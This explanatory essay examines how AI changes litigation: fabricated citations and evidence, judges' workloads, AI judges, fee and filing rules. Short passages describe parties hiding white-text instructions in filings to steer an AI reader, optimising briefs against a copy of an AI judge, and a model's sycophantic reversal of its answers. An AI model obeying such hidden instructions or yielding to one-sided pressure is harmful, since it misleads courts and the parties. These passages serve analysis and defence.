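Hired experts can lean towards their side even when no one picks out the favourable results. In a 2013 experiment, the psychologist Daniel Murrie and his colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from their files. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defence. Courts can appoint their own experts, but in most American cases the parties still choose the experts.

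*Nothing But the Truth* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) found in a laboratory experiment that even experts with bad incentives can help. Participants had 60 seconds to choose between two answers to a maths problem, winning 50 cents if right and losing 50 cents if wrong. Two other people, the experts, had seen the correct answer, and each told participants which to choose. One expert earned money when participants got it right and the other when they got it wrong, but participants didn't know which was which.

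Participants who heard the experts' bare statements made better decisions than a group that had no experts. The gain came from problems on which both experts told the truth, because participants seem to have trusted them when they agreed. A fine for lying or a threat of verification often helped more than bare statements alone, and small fines could work as well as large ones. Letting the experts exchange reasons also helped more, even though the experts didn't become more honest and always ended up recommending different answers.

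In *Competition in the Courtroom* (2009), the same researchers compared participants with high and low maths scores. The low scorers did worse when given only bare statements, but fines, verification and reasons closed the gap. These measures less reliably closed the gap between hard and easy problems. Participants can also check a reason about a maths problem themselves, which jurors usually can't do in a dispute over toxicology.

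In an experiment by Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, experts knew the truth but could misreport it at a cost. Adding a second expert with the opposite interest did not improve decisions. This is compatible with Boudreau and McCubbins's finding, because they compared two experts with none, while this experiment compared two with one.

Very few experiments have directly compared the accuracy of adversarial and inquisitorial procedures. Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022) could name only four on fact-finding. In the earliest, from 1972, John Thibaut and his colleagues found that hearing two opposed lawyers made people rely less on what they had expected before hearing the evidence. In an experiment from 2000, Michael Block and his colleagues hid a damaging fact from the decision maker. Inquisitorial questioning was better at bringing out the fact when only the party it would hurt knew about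 it, but the adversarial procedure did better when the opponent had a hint of it. AI that can search millions of an opponent's emails should provide more such hints.

Another early experiment suggests that extra effort can distort the evidence. In 1973, Allan Lind, Thibaut and Laurens Walker had law students buy facts about a case on behalf of a client. Students acting as adversaries bought more when the early facts went against their client, so the evidence as a whole made the case look closer than it was. If AI makes facts almost free, both sides may collect all of them, and the distortion would then depend on which ones they present.

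### Fabricated cases

Opponents are well placed to catch citations to court decisions that don't exist. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of rulings that deal with false material from generative AI. It had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involved people representing themselves, but more than 800 involved licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

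The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI tools for the fall, and he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. The latest figures may rise as he finds more rulings. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers only decisions, so it leaves out fake citations that no judge wrote about.

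Scientists rarely gain by checking a rival's reference list, whereas a lawyer can embarrass the other side by finding one fake case. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) conservatively estimates that papers in four large archives included 146,932 non-existent references in 2025, and that journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of such errors. The two totals count different things, so they can't show how much difference an opponent makes.

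Checking citations used to cost far more than inventing them, which a chatbot can do in seconds. If a brief cites 40 cases and a lawyer who charges $500 an hour needs 15 minutes to check each one, the bill is $5,000. Free software can now check whether a case exists, and an AI can compare each citation with the decision for a few dollars, so the lawyer only has to read the suspicious ones. But the AI can also be wrong. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study, now well out of date, that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools.

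False descriptions of real cases take more work to catch. In January 2026, the defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI without checking its citations and filed a corrected version. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions, and the defendants had to write to the court again.

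An opponent won't point out mistakes that help it. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded a point unnecessarily or dropped a good argument from an earlier filing. A manufacturer that spots such a mistake in the bakery's brief will keep quiet, so the bakery needs its own lawyer to find it. When the defendant never answers, as in most debt suits, there is no opponent to catch the plaintiff's mistakes. Stanford HAI mentions fake citations in judges' work as well as in prosecutors' filings, and a party can challenge a judge's fake citation only after it has done harm.

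### Fabricated evidence

Fake testimony is harder to expose than a citation to a fake case, because courts publish most of their decisions but there is no public record of what a witness said in private. In 2025 a California judge threw out a housing case, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted AI-generated video of a supposed witness. The video was crude enough for the judge to notice, and later fakes will probably be better.

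The best defence against suspicious evidence is to compare it with something the other side doesn't control. If the bakery produces a fake email from the manufacturer, the manufacturer can search its own servers. If the bakery produces a fake video, the manufacturer can ask for the phone that recorded it or question someone who was there. AI makes many of these comparisons cheaper. But if the bakery invents a recording of a conversation with an employee who has since died, and says it has lost the phone, the manufacturer may have nothing to compare the recording with. Giving both sides the same AI budget doesn't fix this, because the missing evidence isn't on either side's computers.

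Honest evidence also becomes easier to attack. A party can claim that a real recording is fake, or use AI to find every small inconsistency in a truthful witness's account. Fluet and Lanzi (2021) model cross-examination in which one side tries to persuade the decision maker that the other is hiding information. In their model, decisions get worse because the truth too often looks false and both sides have less reason to gather information. More information reaches the decision maker if a witness's own lawyer can question them again after cross-examination. But this extra questioning takes more of the court's time, even if it costs the parties little to prepare.

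## What happens when the judge's time is the limit?

Parties with AI can prepare more motions, exhibits and questions for almost nothing, but the judge still has to read and hear them. The delay this causes depends mostly on how busy the judge already is.

### How a queue grows

Suppose a judge takes one working day, on average, to decide a motion. Motions arrive at random, some take longer than others, and the judge deals with them in order. The load is the share of the judge's time that they fill. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from filing to decision is

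T = s / (1 − load)

where s is the average time the judge spends on one motion.

| Load | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 days |
| 80% | 5 days |
| 90% | 10 days |
| 95% | 20 days |

A judge can catch up after a busy month only by using free time. At 80% load, one day in five is free, and at 95%, one day in twenty. At 100%, the queue grows without limit. A judge who works 250 days a year and receives 275 motions that each take a day falls 25 further behind every year. After four years, a new motion waits about 100 working days.

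AI can add to a judge's load because parties may file more motions and make each one longer. If a judge at 80% load gets 10% more motions, and each takes 10% longer to handle, the load rises to 96.8% and the average time to a decision goes from 5 days to about 34. For the same reason, small improvements can also shorten the wait considerably. If the judge then handles each motion in a fifth less time, the average falls to just under 4 days.

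Real courts usually take criminal cases before civil ones, partly because federal law sets a deadline for starting a criminal trial. Suppose criminal motions fill 40% of the judge's time, civil motions fill 55%, and the judge always takes a waiting criminal motion next. A criminal motion then takes about 2.6 days and a civil one about 33, although the average across all motions is still 20.

Courts also sort cases by difficulty and dispose of the easy ones quickly, and people settle or give up when the wait gets too long. This keeps real queues from growing forever, but it favours whoever can wait longer. A three-year wait is easier for an insurer than for an injured worker.

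### Why haven't cases slowed down?

Shah and Levy found that federal cases involving people without lawyers took about as long in 2025 as before AI, although there were many more such cases. This doesn't prove that courts had time to spare, though they may have, because most of a lawsuit's length comes from fixed deadlines and the parties' own preparation. If a 300-day case includes ten days of waiting for the judge, doubling that wait would make the case only about 3% longer.

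Many of the new cases also end early. Cohen-Sasson points out that complaints with signs of AI drafting add work mostly at the first stage of screening, because judges dismiss them sooner and more often. These quick dismissals hold down the average length of a case but still take up court time.

Judges may also be giving each case less attention, which wouldn't show up in case durations. *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* (Arbel, 2025) cites research by the legal scholar Bert Huang on a surge of immigration cases in some federal appeals courts. After the surge, the judges began to examine ordinary civil appeals less closely, which Huang called "lightened scrutiny". A study of Israeli courts found that judges put more work into each case when their caseloads fell.

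At least one tribunal says it has already slowed down. *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?* (Tomlinson and Meers, 2026) quotes the head of Australia's Fair Work Commission, which handles workplace disputes. The commission's caseload rose from a little over 30,000 a year to about 44,000 in 2024–25, and he expected 50,000 to 55,000 the following year. He thinks AI is the main cause, and says the commission's performance "has now started to slip" despite efforts to add capacity. He doesn't seem to have measured AI's share, but his account is a reason not to read too much into the federal figures.

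### Shorter hearings, more clerks and stricter screening

A court that changes nothing gets longer delays. It can avoid them by spending less time on each case. Cutting hour-long hearings to 45 minutes, for instance, frees a quarter of the hearing time. But some witnesses and arguments then get too little attention, and nobody can easily tell which.

Judges can also delegate. Federal judges have law clerks, who research and draft, and magistrate judges, who manage discovery and recommend how to rule on many larger motions. Curl and colleagues describe state courts that went further to handle large numbers of debt cases, running "judgeless courtrooms" with lax standards of evidence. Delegation may save less time once parties have AI. A party that dislikes a magistrate judge's recommendation on a motion to dismiss can object, and the district judge must then review the disputed points afresh.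 The cost of writing an objection used to discourage weak ones, but AI could remove most of that cost.

Of the possible responses, Arbel worries most about stricter screening. He compares many legal rules to thermostats, because courts and legislatures tighten them when too many cases arrive. In 2007 and 2009 the Supreme Court began requiring complaints to include facts that make a claim plausible, largely because discovery had become so expensive. Arbel cites evidence that this had little effect on filings except among people without lawyers, who also faced more dismissals. In 2013 the Court made it harder for workers to prove that an employer had retaliated against them, partly because an easier test might encourage frivolous claims. If courts and legislatures respond to more filings in the same way, people who can finally afford to sue may have fewer rights to enforce.

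AI also weakens this kind of screening. Arbel likens a detailed complaint to "proof of work", since someone who takes the trouble to write one probably believes in the case. A chatbot can turn a vague grievance into a detailed complaint in a minute, and may invent some of the details. Judges would then have to demand more detail to screen cases as well as before, and people who write their own complaints without AI would have the most trouble meeting the new standard. Courts can also limit what the parties file, but those limits harm some people too.

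### Twice as many cases, or five times?

Arbel writes that a doubling of litigation is "not implausible", but that most of the potential litigation will never become lawsuits. He mentions a twofold or fivefold increase only as a possible scale when discussing what extra capacity would cost. Curl and colleagues report his view less cautiously, saying that he predicts a two- to fivefold increase and calling the estimate rough but conservative.

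Arbel's reasoning starts with the legal problems that people leave unresolved. Low-income Americans get little or no legal help with 92% of their serious civil problems. One estimate is that about 120 million legal problems go unresolved each year, though elsewhere he uses 75 million. State courts handle about 100 million cases a year, so sending every unresolved problem to court would raise their caseload by 75% to 120%. Reaching five times the current caseload would take something more, such as several suits from one problem or many weak claims that nobody now counts as a legal need. Arbel does expect AI to bring in people who don't yet think of their trouble as a legal matter. He asked ChatGPT about a landlord who wanted a tenant to pay for removing mould, and the answer was that the landlord is normally responsible.

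He also says readers should consider his main claim disproven if AI has had no noticeable effect on litigation within five to eight years. The early federal figures support his claim, but they cover a tiny part of American litigation and don't yet show anything close to a doubling.

Courts could add judges, but Arbel doubts that anyone will pay for enough of them. American civil legal aid has a budget of about $2.7 billion a year, and the federal courts cost $9.4 billion. Moving all the legal aid money to the federal courts would raise their budget by less than 30%, and would leave none of it for the state courts, where most people's cases are. Curl and colleagues are more hopeful, and suggest paying for more judges by taxing legal services or the investors who fund lawsuits in return for a share of the winnings. Revenue from a tax on legal services would grow with litigation only if the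 parties' legal bills grew too. If AI makes legal work nearly free and the parties don't do much more of it, that revenue would fall while the courts still needed money for more judges.

### AI in the judge's office

Arbel prefers to give judges AI for reading and research. It could summarise each exhibit, or answer questions such as whether a brief mentions a meeting in Switzerland. Suppose a judge spends 40% of the day reading and AI removes 90% of that time. The judge could then handle about 56% more cases, which is a big improvement but less than double. The rest of the day goes on hearings, decisions and managing cases, which are meant to have the judge's own attention.

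In July 2025, the federal courts' administrative office issued interim guidance that allows judges and their staff to use AI and lets each court set its own policy. It warns them to check the output and not to delegate core functions such as deciding a case. In 2025, two federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, withdrew rulings after their staff had used chatbots and let errors through. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* refers to a ban on using AI to draft rulings, which Shah and Levy would like the courts to reconsider, but the interim guidance is less strict than that.

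Surveys suggest that most federal judges now use AI in some way, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a University of Chicago Law School report on an April 2026 lecture by the legal scholar Eric Posner. That use may range from a search tool to a draft opinion. The best-known judge to use AI openly is Kevin Newsom, an appeals judge who asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He found the answers helpful, although the court decided the case on a different issue.

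Supreme Court justices have been warier. Amy Coney Barrett has said that generative AI would be insecure and that the Court's opinions are not AI-generated. The advocate Neal Katyal prepared for a tariff case with an AI trained on every question the justices had asked in 25 years of oral argument. TaxProf Blog's *The AI Arms Race in Supreme Court Litigation May Be Asymmetric* points out that the justices could hardly prepare for him the same way, because a justice may hear 70 cases a year for decades, while most advocates before the Court argue between five and twenty in a career.

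### Brazil's head start

Brazil's courts were congested long before chatbots. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), whose first author is a Brazilian federal judge, reports about 83.8 million active cases in 2023. Only about 12% of cases settle, and the average judge closes more than 2,000 a year, or 8.6 final rulings per working day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than an hour per ruling, even before hearings and procedural orders.

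The courts responded by building their own AI. A survey by the National Council of Justice, which oversees them, found 157 AI projects in 43 courts, with 92 in regular use (CNJ, 2025). More than half of the projects use generative AI, mainly to draft orders and judgments. A binding resolution from March 2025 requires a person to review AI-written text before it goes into a decision. A judge with 8.6 rulings to get through in a day could easily end up only skimming that text.

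Brazilian courts decided 44.6 million cases in 2024, 28.2% more than the year before, and closed 7.5 million more than they received, according to Computação Brasil (2026). At the end of the year, 80.6 million were still pending. AI can't be credited with most of the gain, because many of the tools date only from 2024 or 2025, and a new rule in 2024 let courts close large numbers of small, dormant tax cases.

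New cases also keep coming, with more than 15 million in the first half of 2025, according to Portulans Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian Courts* (2025). In Chambers' *The AI Arms Race in the Courts*, Brazilian lawyers describe companies answering automated claims with automated defences. If that spreads, faster judges may make suing more attractive, since the wait is part of what deters people.

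### How do AI systems decide cases?

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) asked GPT-4o to rule on an appeal from an international war crimes conviction, a case that researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. The case had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or not, and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or didn't. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not. The human judges had shown the opposite pattern.

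In a second experiment, the judges and the AI models decided which state's law should govern a dispute. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes wrong, while the models applied the rules correctly every time. But the researchers counted any departure from the law as an error, and some legal tests deliberately leave room for judgment. Posner notes that law students tend to apply rules as rigidly as the AI did, and asks whether anyone would want law students as judges.

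*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared the sentences given by GPT, Gemini and Claude with those given by 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did. This consistency gives defendants some protection against the chance of drawing a harsh judge, but a consistent mistake would affect every defendant.

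Other tests have gone badly. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that examiners found "cardinal errors" in models' answers to the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that rewording a question about the meaning of a legal text could greatly change a model's answer. The models in both studies are now well out of date, so the specific failures may be gone. Sensitivity to wording is harder to eliminate, and it matters most when two opposing sides choose the wording.

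*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested this using 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four AI models of different ability acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments. Twenty AI set-ups acted as judges in about 24,000 trials, reading the facts and one argument from each side in each trial. Every advocate appeared on both sides of the cases at random, so each would have won about half the time if only the merits mattered.

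The stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the best advocate faced the worst, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, or 66% to 79% when the judge was a large commercial model. Nobody gave the same pairs of arguments to human judges, who also respond to good advocacy, so the study doesn't show whether AI judges are easier to sway.

The order of the arguments also affected who won, which is harder to defend. Suttle and Lillis swapped the two sides' positions in the trials between the best and worst advocates. The winner changed in 11% to 18% of trials when the large commercial models judged, and in 58% when a small version of GPT-5 judged with minimal reasoning. The small model probably couldn't tell a strong argument from a weak one, which would explain why it had looked like one of the hardest to persuade.

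Seeing arguments from both sides seems to help some models. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an answer and was then shown only an argument against it, it changed that answer 55% to 66% of the time. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to chatbots' tendency to agree with their users, which has less effect when two parties want opposite things.

### Practising on a copy of the judge

If a court decides cases with an AI system that the parties can also use, their lawyers can try a brief on it a thousand times, starting fresh each time. They can't do this with a human judge, though they can study her past rulings.

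Suppose the bakery suing over its oven can write many versions of its brief from the same facts. Suppose also that the versions' chances of winning before this AI judge follow a bell curve, with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the bakery can measure those chances exactly, the best of ten versions has about a 58% chance, the best of 1,000 about 66%, and the best of 10,000 about 69%. Testing 1,000 versions 100 times each, at a cent a test, would cost $1,000. Each estimate would typically be off by about 5 points, so the bakery would want to retest the versions that scored best.

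The manufacturer can do the same, which may make the odds even again. But the AI judge would then read two briefs that the parties chose for their effect on it, perhaps because of a turn of phrase that has nothing to do with ovens. This is like an expert running a hundred analyses and presenting one, except that every sentence in the brief could be true.

A human judge who relies on AI summaries has a milder version of the problem. A party can keep rewriting its brief until the AI's summary favours it, even though the AI, unlike the parties, has no stake in the outcome, as Arbel says. More crudely, a party can hide instructions to the AI in a filing, for example in white text on a white page. In June 2026 Brazil's National Council of Justice told courts to prevent, detect and audit such hidden commands (CNJ's *Nota Técnica N. 2635739*, 2026).

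Courts could make it less useful for parties to practise on an AI judge by choosing at random among several models after the briefs are in. They could also run each case with the arguments in both orders and send it to a person if the results differ. In Suttle and Lillis's hard cases, that would have sent 11% to 18% of the large commercial models' trials to a person. This check wouldn't catch a phrase that sways the model in either order. Keeping the model secret would help more, but losing parties would find it harder to challenge how the court reached its decision. A debt collector with 10,000 past cases could also learn a lot about a secret model from the results, while a defendant with one case could not.

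### Arbitration without a queue

Private arbitration may adopt AI judges before the courts do, because the parties can agree to their own procedure. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued only in writing. It drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews and signs. Feiner notes in *All rise for JudgeGPT* that an AI decision-maker wouldn't run out of hours for its cases. Human review still limits the number of cases, but if reviewing a draft takes two hours and deciding the case without AI would take twenty, one arbitrator can handle ten times as many.

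Curl and colleagues see some good in AI arbitration if both sides freely choose it. Someone facing an automated debt suit might prefer a quick answer to years of waiting, and the courts would have more time for everyone else. Researchers could also compare AI and human decisions on cost, speed and satisfaction, though the people who choose AI may have simpler disputes. But many consumers and employees never choose arbitration, because a company puts it in a contract they can't negotiate. A company that picks the AI arbitrator for all its customers' disputes also has good reason to practise its arguments on it. Scholars disagree about whether American law allows a non-human arbitrator, partly because the federal statute uses pronouns such as "he or they".

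### Does the judge have to be human?

Federal judges probably have to be human. Curl and colleagues think that Article III of the Constitution, which establishes the federal courts, likely requires it. That doesn't settle whether private arbitrators must be human, or whether having human judges is a good idea.

Posner argues that AI systems can't reliably explain themselves, because the reasons they give may not be what produced the decision. Human judges have the same problem, and Posner says they often justify decisions differently from how they make them. But a human judge can be questioned by colleagues, criticised by name and, in many American states, voted out. Posner wants a human to "flip the coin so we can argue about it" when a case could go either way.

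The legal scholar Aziz Huq has examined whether people have a right to a human decision. Experiments that Arbel cites suggest that people see human judges as fairer than AI ones, and losers are more likely to accept a decision they think was fair. This perception may change as people get used to AI, so it is a weaker reason than accountability for keeping human judges permanently.

The boldest argument for AI judges is that they would make rulings predictable. In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) imagines a country where an AI system called Judge.AI applies the law as written and tells people in advance how it would rule. The bakery could ask before signing a contract, and many disputes would never start. But because the advance answers would match the rulings, a company could also adjust a contract term one word at a time until Judge.AI approved it, and end up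 with a term that the legislature would have banned if it had thought of it.

Abramowicz makes a more practical argument in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will AI Make Law Productive?*. Most cases now end in settlements that only roughly reflect who was right, because trials cost so much. If "robojudges" could come close to what careful groups of people would decide, far more disputes could be decided on their facts. This argument is weak where AI would replace a week-long trial before an attentive judge, but much stronger where it would replace the four minutes that a court attorney in Los Angeles has to check a default judgment.

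## Which rules limit the escalation, and whom do they exclude?

A court that can't get more judges, and won't hand its cases to AI, can limit what the parties send it. It can cap the quantity, as page limits and timed hearings do, or it can charge for each filing. Either method can limit the parties' work to the same level, but the parties pay far more under a charge.

### A cap or a charge?

In the $1 million contest where only effort counts and a unit of legal work costs $5, each side does 50,000 units and spends $250,000. If the court allows each side only 500 units, each does all 500 and spends $2,500.

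Suppose the court instead charges $495 for every unit. A unit then costs a party $500, as it did before AI, so each side again chooses 500 units and spends $250,000, saving nothing. Only $2,500 of that pays for legal work. The other $247,500 goes to the court, which is enough to pay a federal district judge for about a year.

The choice matters even more to a side that is short of money. Suppose one side has only $5,000, while the other can spend as much as is worthwhile.

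| Rule | Units per side if both can pay | Spending per side if both can pay | Chance of winning with only $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 50,000 | $250,000 | 7% |
| Charge of $495 a unit | 500 | $250,000 | 7% |
| Cap of 500 units | 500 | $2,500 | 50% |

With no limit, the poorer side's $5,000 buys 1,000 units, and the richer side does best by buying about 13,100. The charge cuts both amounts by a factor of 100, so the odds stay the same. The cap stops the richer side from using its money.

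Equal caps can also make decisions less accurate. In the example based on Froeb and Kobayashi's model, the jury correctly awards the bakery $75,000 because the bakery presents three times as many service reports as the manufacturer. If the court caps each side at 500 reports and both reach the cap, the jury sees an even split and awards $50,000. The judge could reduce this error by asking how many reports each side had to read to find its 500.

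### More work behind each page

Courts can count pages, questions and hours but not the work behind them, so a party can get round a limit by putting more work into each one. Federal rules limit the main brief in an appeal to 13,000 words, but a party with AI can draft thousands of versions and file the best one. The rules also limit a deposition to one day of seven hours and written questions to 25, including "discrete subparts", because lawyers would otherwise pack several questions into one.

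Suppose a 50-page brief used to take 500 units of work, or ten a page. If polishing those pages helped as much as adding new ones, each side would still put in 50,000 units despite the cap, or 1,000 a page, and the cap would save nothing. Polishing probably helps less than that. If r, which measures how strongly effort affects the result, is 0.2 for work on a fixed number of pages, each side will spend $50,000. That is a fifth of the $250,000 each would spend without the cap, but twenty times the $2,500 that 500 units would cost.

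A limit of 50 pages per side can protect the judge's time even when it fails to save the parties money. It works best if it covers the whole case, because a limit on each motion encourages more motions, and a limit that leaves out appendices encourages longer appendices. Some trial judges give each side a fixed number of hours and run a clock whenever its lawyers are questioning a witness, so a side that spends an hour on a minor point has an hour less for the rest.

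Short filings make selective evidence harder to spot because an expert has less room to describe the analyses that failed. A court that limits pages should therefore exempt the full list of analyses from the limit.

Page caps do the most harm to people whose cases really are complicated. They also hurt people writing without a lawyer or AI, because explaining a dispute briefly takes skill. Judges can allow extra pages, but a party with AI can write a convincing request for them in every case.

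### Filing fees and mass arbitration

In the earlier example of a person suing alone, who wins 30% of the time and faces $3,000 worth of drafting, AI lowered the smallest claim worth bringing from $10,000 to $1,000. A filing fee of $2,700 would raise it to $10,000 again. But someone who had to write the complaint without AI would face both the fee and the drafting, so their smallest claim worth bringing would be $19,000.

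Federal courts can waive their $405 filing fee for people who can't afford it. If the fee were $2,700, a waiver would protect the poorest plaintiffs but also remove the deterrent to their weak claims, while people just above the income limit would pay in full. A court could refund the fee to anyone whose complaint survives a motion to dismiss, though plaintiffs would still have to pay the $2,700 up front. After refunds, the fee would average $540 for claims with an 80% chance of surviving and $2,430 for claims with a 10% chance.

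A fee discourages escalation only if the party that escalates has to pay it. Many American companies learned this from their own contracts, which send disputes to private arbitration and forbid class actions, in which one suit covers thousands of people. Few customers or workers will arbitrate alone over a small sum. Companies often agreed to pay most of the arbitration fees to help make the clauses enforceable.

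In 2019, lawyers for DoorDash couriers filed thousands of separate arbitration demands at once. DoorDash owed about $1,900 in opening fees for each demand and refused to pay. In February 2020 a federal judge ordered it to arbitrate with 5,010 couriers, which meant about $9.5 million in fees before an arbitrator had heard any of their cases. A company facing a $1,900 fee has reason to settle a $200 claim for any amount up to that fee, even if the claim is weak.

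To bring a mass arbitration, a law firm used to need enough staff to prepare thousands of demands. AI can now do much of that work. Davis Wright Tremaine's *AI-Generated Claims Become Litigation Pressure* (2026) warns businesses that cheap tools can produce arbitration submissions "quickly and at scale", but also tells them not to assume that a claim written with AI lacks merit. The American Arbitration Association now charges a flat fee to open a mass filing and collects the larger fees for individual cases later. Some companies have rewritten their arbitration clauses so that arbitrators hear the cases in small batches, which can leave the last claimants waiting for years.

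### Should the loser pay?

Fee shifting looks like an obvious cure for escalation, because a party that fights a bad case to the end has to pay for both sides. But it gives both sides reason to spend more on any case they do fight, as Katz explains in *Indemnity of Legal Fees* (1998). Let x and y be what the plaintiff and the defendant spend, in dollars. If each side pays its own lawyers, the plaintiff expects to gain

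p·V − x

where p is the chance of winning and V the stakes. If the loser pays for everything, the plaintiff expects to gain

p·V − (1 − p)·(x + y)

Fee shifting makes winning worth more, because the loser pays both sides' legal bills. It also lowers the expected cost of each extra dollar of legal work, because a party pays that dollar only if it loses. If both sides think the favourite has a 90% chance of winning, an extra dollar of work has an expected cost of ten cents for the favourite and ninety cents for the underdog. The favourite therefore has more reason to raise its spending.

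In an even contest, full fee shifting raises each side's spending from rV/4 to

rV / (2(1 − r))

With r at 0.5 and $1 million at stake, spending rises from $125,000 a side to $500,000. As r approaches 1, the second figure rises without limit. The price of a unit of work doesn't appear in either formula, so cheap AI doesn't change either amount.

The higher bills may also keep people out of court. In this example the plaintiff has an even chance of winning $1 million or paying $1 million in costs, so suing is worth nothing on average. Fee shifting can also make settlement harder by widening the disagreement between the two sides. If the plaintiff sees a 60% chance of winning $1 million, the defendant puts that chance at 50%, and a trial would cost each side $250,000, their estimates of the average payment to the plaintiff differ by $100,000 when each pays its own lawyers. Under fee shifting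 the estimates differ by $150,000, because the two sides also disagree about who is likely to pay the fees. The total cost of litigation depends on the number of cases as well as the cost of each, and Katz concludes that economists can't reliably say whether fee shifting raises or lowers that total.

Courts can reduce the extra spending by limiting the legal costs that the winner recovers from the loser. In 2010, one of the two courts that hear intellectual property cases in England and Wales capped recoverable costs at £50,000. *The Effect of Fee Shifting on Litigation* (Helmers, Lefouili and colleagues, 2021) compares that court with the other, which had no cap, using more than 2,000 case files from 2007 to 2013. After the reform, more patent cases were filed and larger plaintiffs spent less. Smaller plaintiffs settled more often but won less often, perhaps because some of them brought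 weaker cases once losing cost less. The capped court also began to control evidence and hearing time more strictly in 2010, so the cap may not explain all of the drop in spending.

Full fee shifting is most frightening for people with modest savings, because a large company can absorb a loss and someone with no assets couldn't pay an award anyway. In July 2026 a Florida appeals court upheld an award of more than $65,000 in fees and costs against a woman who was representing herself, according to Mealey's *Panel Affirms $65K Attorney Fee And Costs Award* (2026). The judges saw signs of AI in her brief, which they said was full of "legal double talk".

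*An Analysis of Fee-Shifting Based on the Margin of Victory* (1994) shows that when litigation costs little compared with the stakes, plaintiffs may bring frivolous suits whether or not the loser has to pay the winner's legal fees. Under a margin-of-victory rule, the loser pays those fees only after losing badly. This spares someone who loses a close case, but the judge has to decide how close it was.

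### Who should pay for discovery?

Under a requester-pays rule, the party that asks for documents pays for the search. This removes the incentive to send a request that costs $500 to write and $50,000 to answer. Katz notes that ordinary fee shifting, in which the loser pays the winner's costs, may also discourage such requests. A party with an even chance of losing would expect to pay about $25,000 of the $50,000.

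The requester-pays rule hurts people whose evidence is in their opponent's files. Under it, Laura Zubulake would have had to pay about $274,000 for the search and review of UBS's backup tapes before knowing whether the emails would help her. Even the share the judge charged her was about $41,500. Cheap AI review makes the rule less harsh, because the same search might now cost a few thousand dollars. But a company has little reason to choose the cheapest software when its opponent is paying, so the judge could limit what the requester owes to the price of a standard AI search.

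### Signing for what the AI wrote

By May 2026, at least eight of Florida's twenty judicial circuits required people to disclose or certify their use of AI in court filings, and one also required the name of the tool, according to RumbergerKirk's *Sounding Right, Being Wrong*. That month the Florida Supreme Court replaced these orders with a statewide rule. Local courts may no longer require people to disclose AI use. Instead, anyone who signs a filing, including people without a lawyer, vouches that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

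Federal courts set their own rules on AI use. A judge in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida makes everyone certify either that they didn't use generative AI to draft a filing or that a person checked the output. The seven district judges in western North Carolina go further and forbid AI for legal research, according to FordHarrison's *Hey Claude, Write Me a Lawsuit* (2026). A large law firm can have its staff do the research instead, but a person suing without a lawyer may have no other way to find the law.

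Certification makes filings more accurate but limits their number only indirectly, through the time needed to check citations. A 200-page brief full of real cases can satisfy the citation rule. But RumbergerKirk reports that one Florida appeals court doesn't let people rely on AI to check citations, so someone has to spend about ten hours checking a brief with 40 citations, however quickly the AI wrote it. A lawyer can bill those hours to a client, but a warehouse worker without a lawyer has to find them after work and may not be able to tell whether a case supports the argument.

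It isn't clear how well penalties deter people. In August 2026, the court in *Capital Standard v. U.S. Bank National Assoc* (2026) noted that Charlotin's database listed 497 American cases in which lawyers had relied on AI hallucinations, even though the problem was by then well known. New cases have recently fallen worldwide, but better AI tools, rather than penalties, may explain the fall.

Judges can also be wrong about who used AI. In September 2026, Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal criticised a family lawyer for what it called "AI slop" and warned that courts could "drown in a flood of filings". The lawyer denies using AI to write court documents, according to Wilkins's *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad* (2026). With a rule against pointless or incomprehensible filings, courts would not have to decide who or what wrote them.

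### Shutting out repeat filers

On 18 November 2026 the same court banned a disbarred lawyer with a fraud conviction from filing documents in his case without a lawyer. He had filed more than 70 since April 2025, many of them generated with AI, according to *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says* (Hill, 2026). The clerk must reject anything he sends unless a lawyer in good standing has signed it, so the ban also covers documents he writes without AI.

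Courts used such bans before AI. In 2024, a Florida District Court of Appeal imposed one for repetitive filings, in an order that doesn't mention AI. The court explained that the person must first receive notice and a chance to respond. This requirement protects people from hasty bans but gives judges more to read. Bans can't do much about many new litigants who each file a few bad documents, and most of the AI-flagged complaints in Cohen-Sasson's study came from people with no earlier case in the sample.

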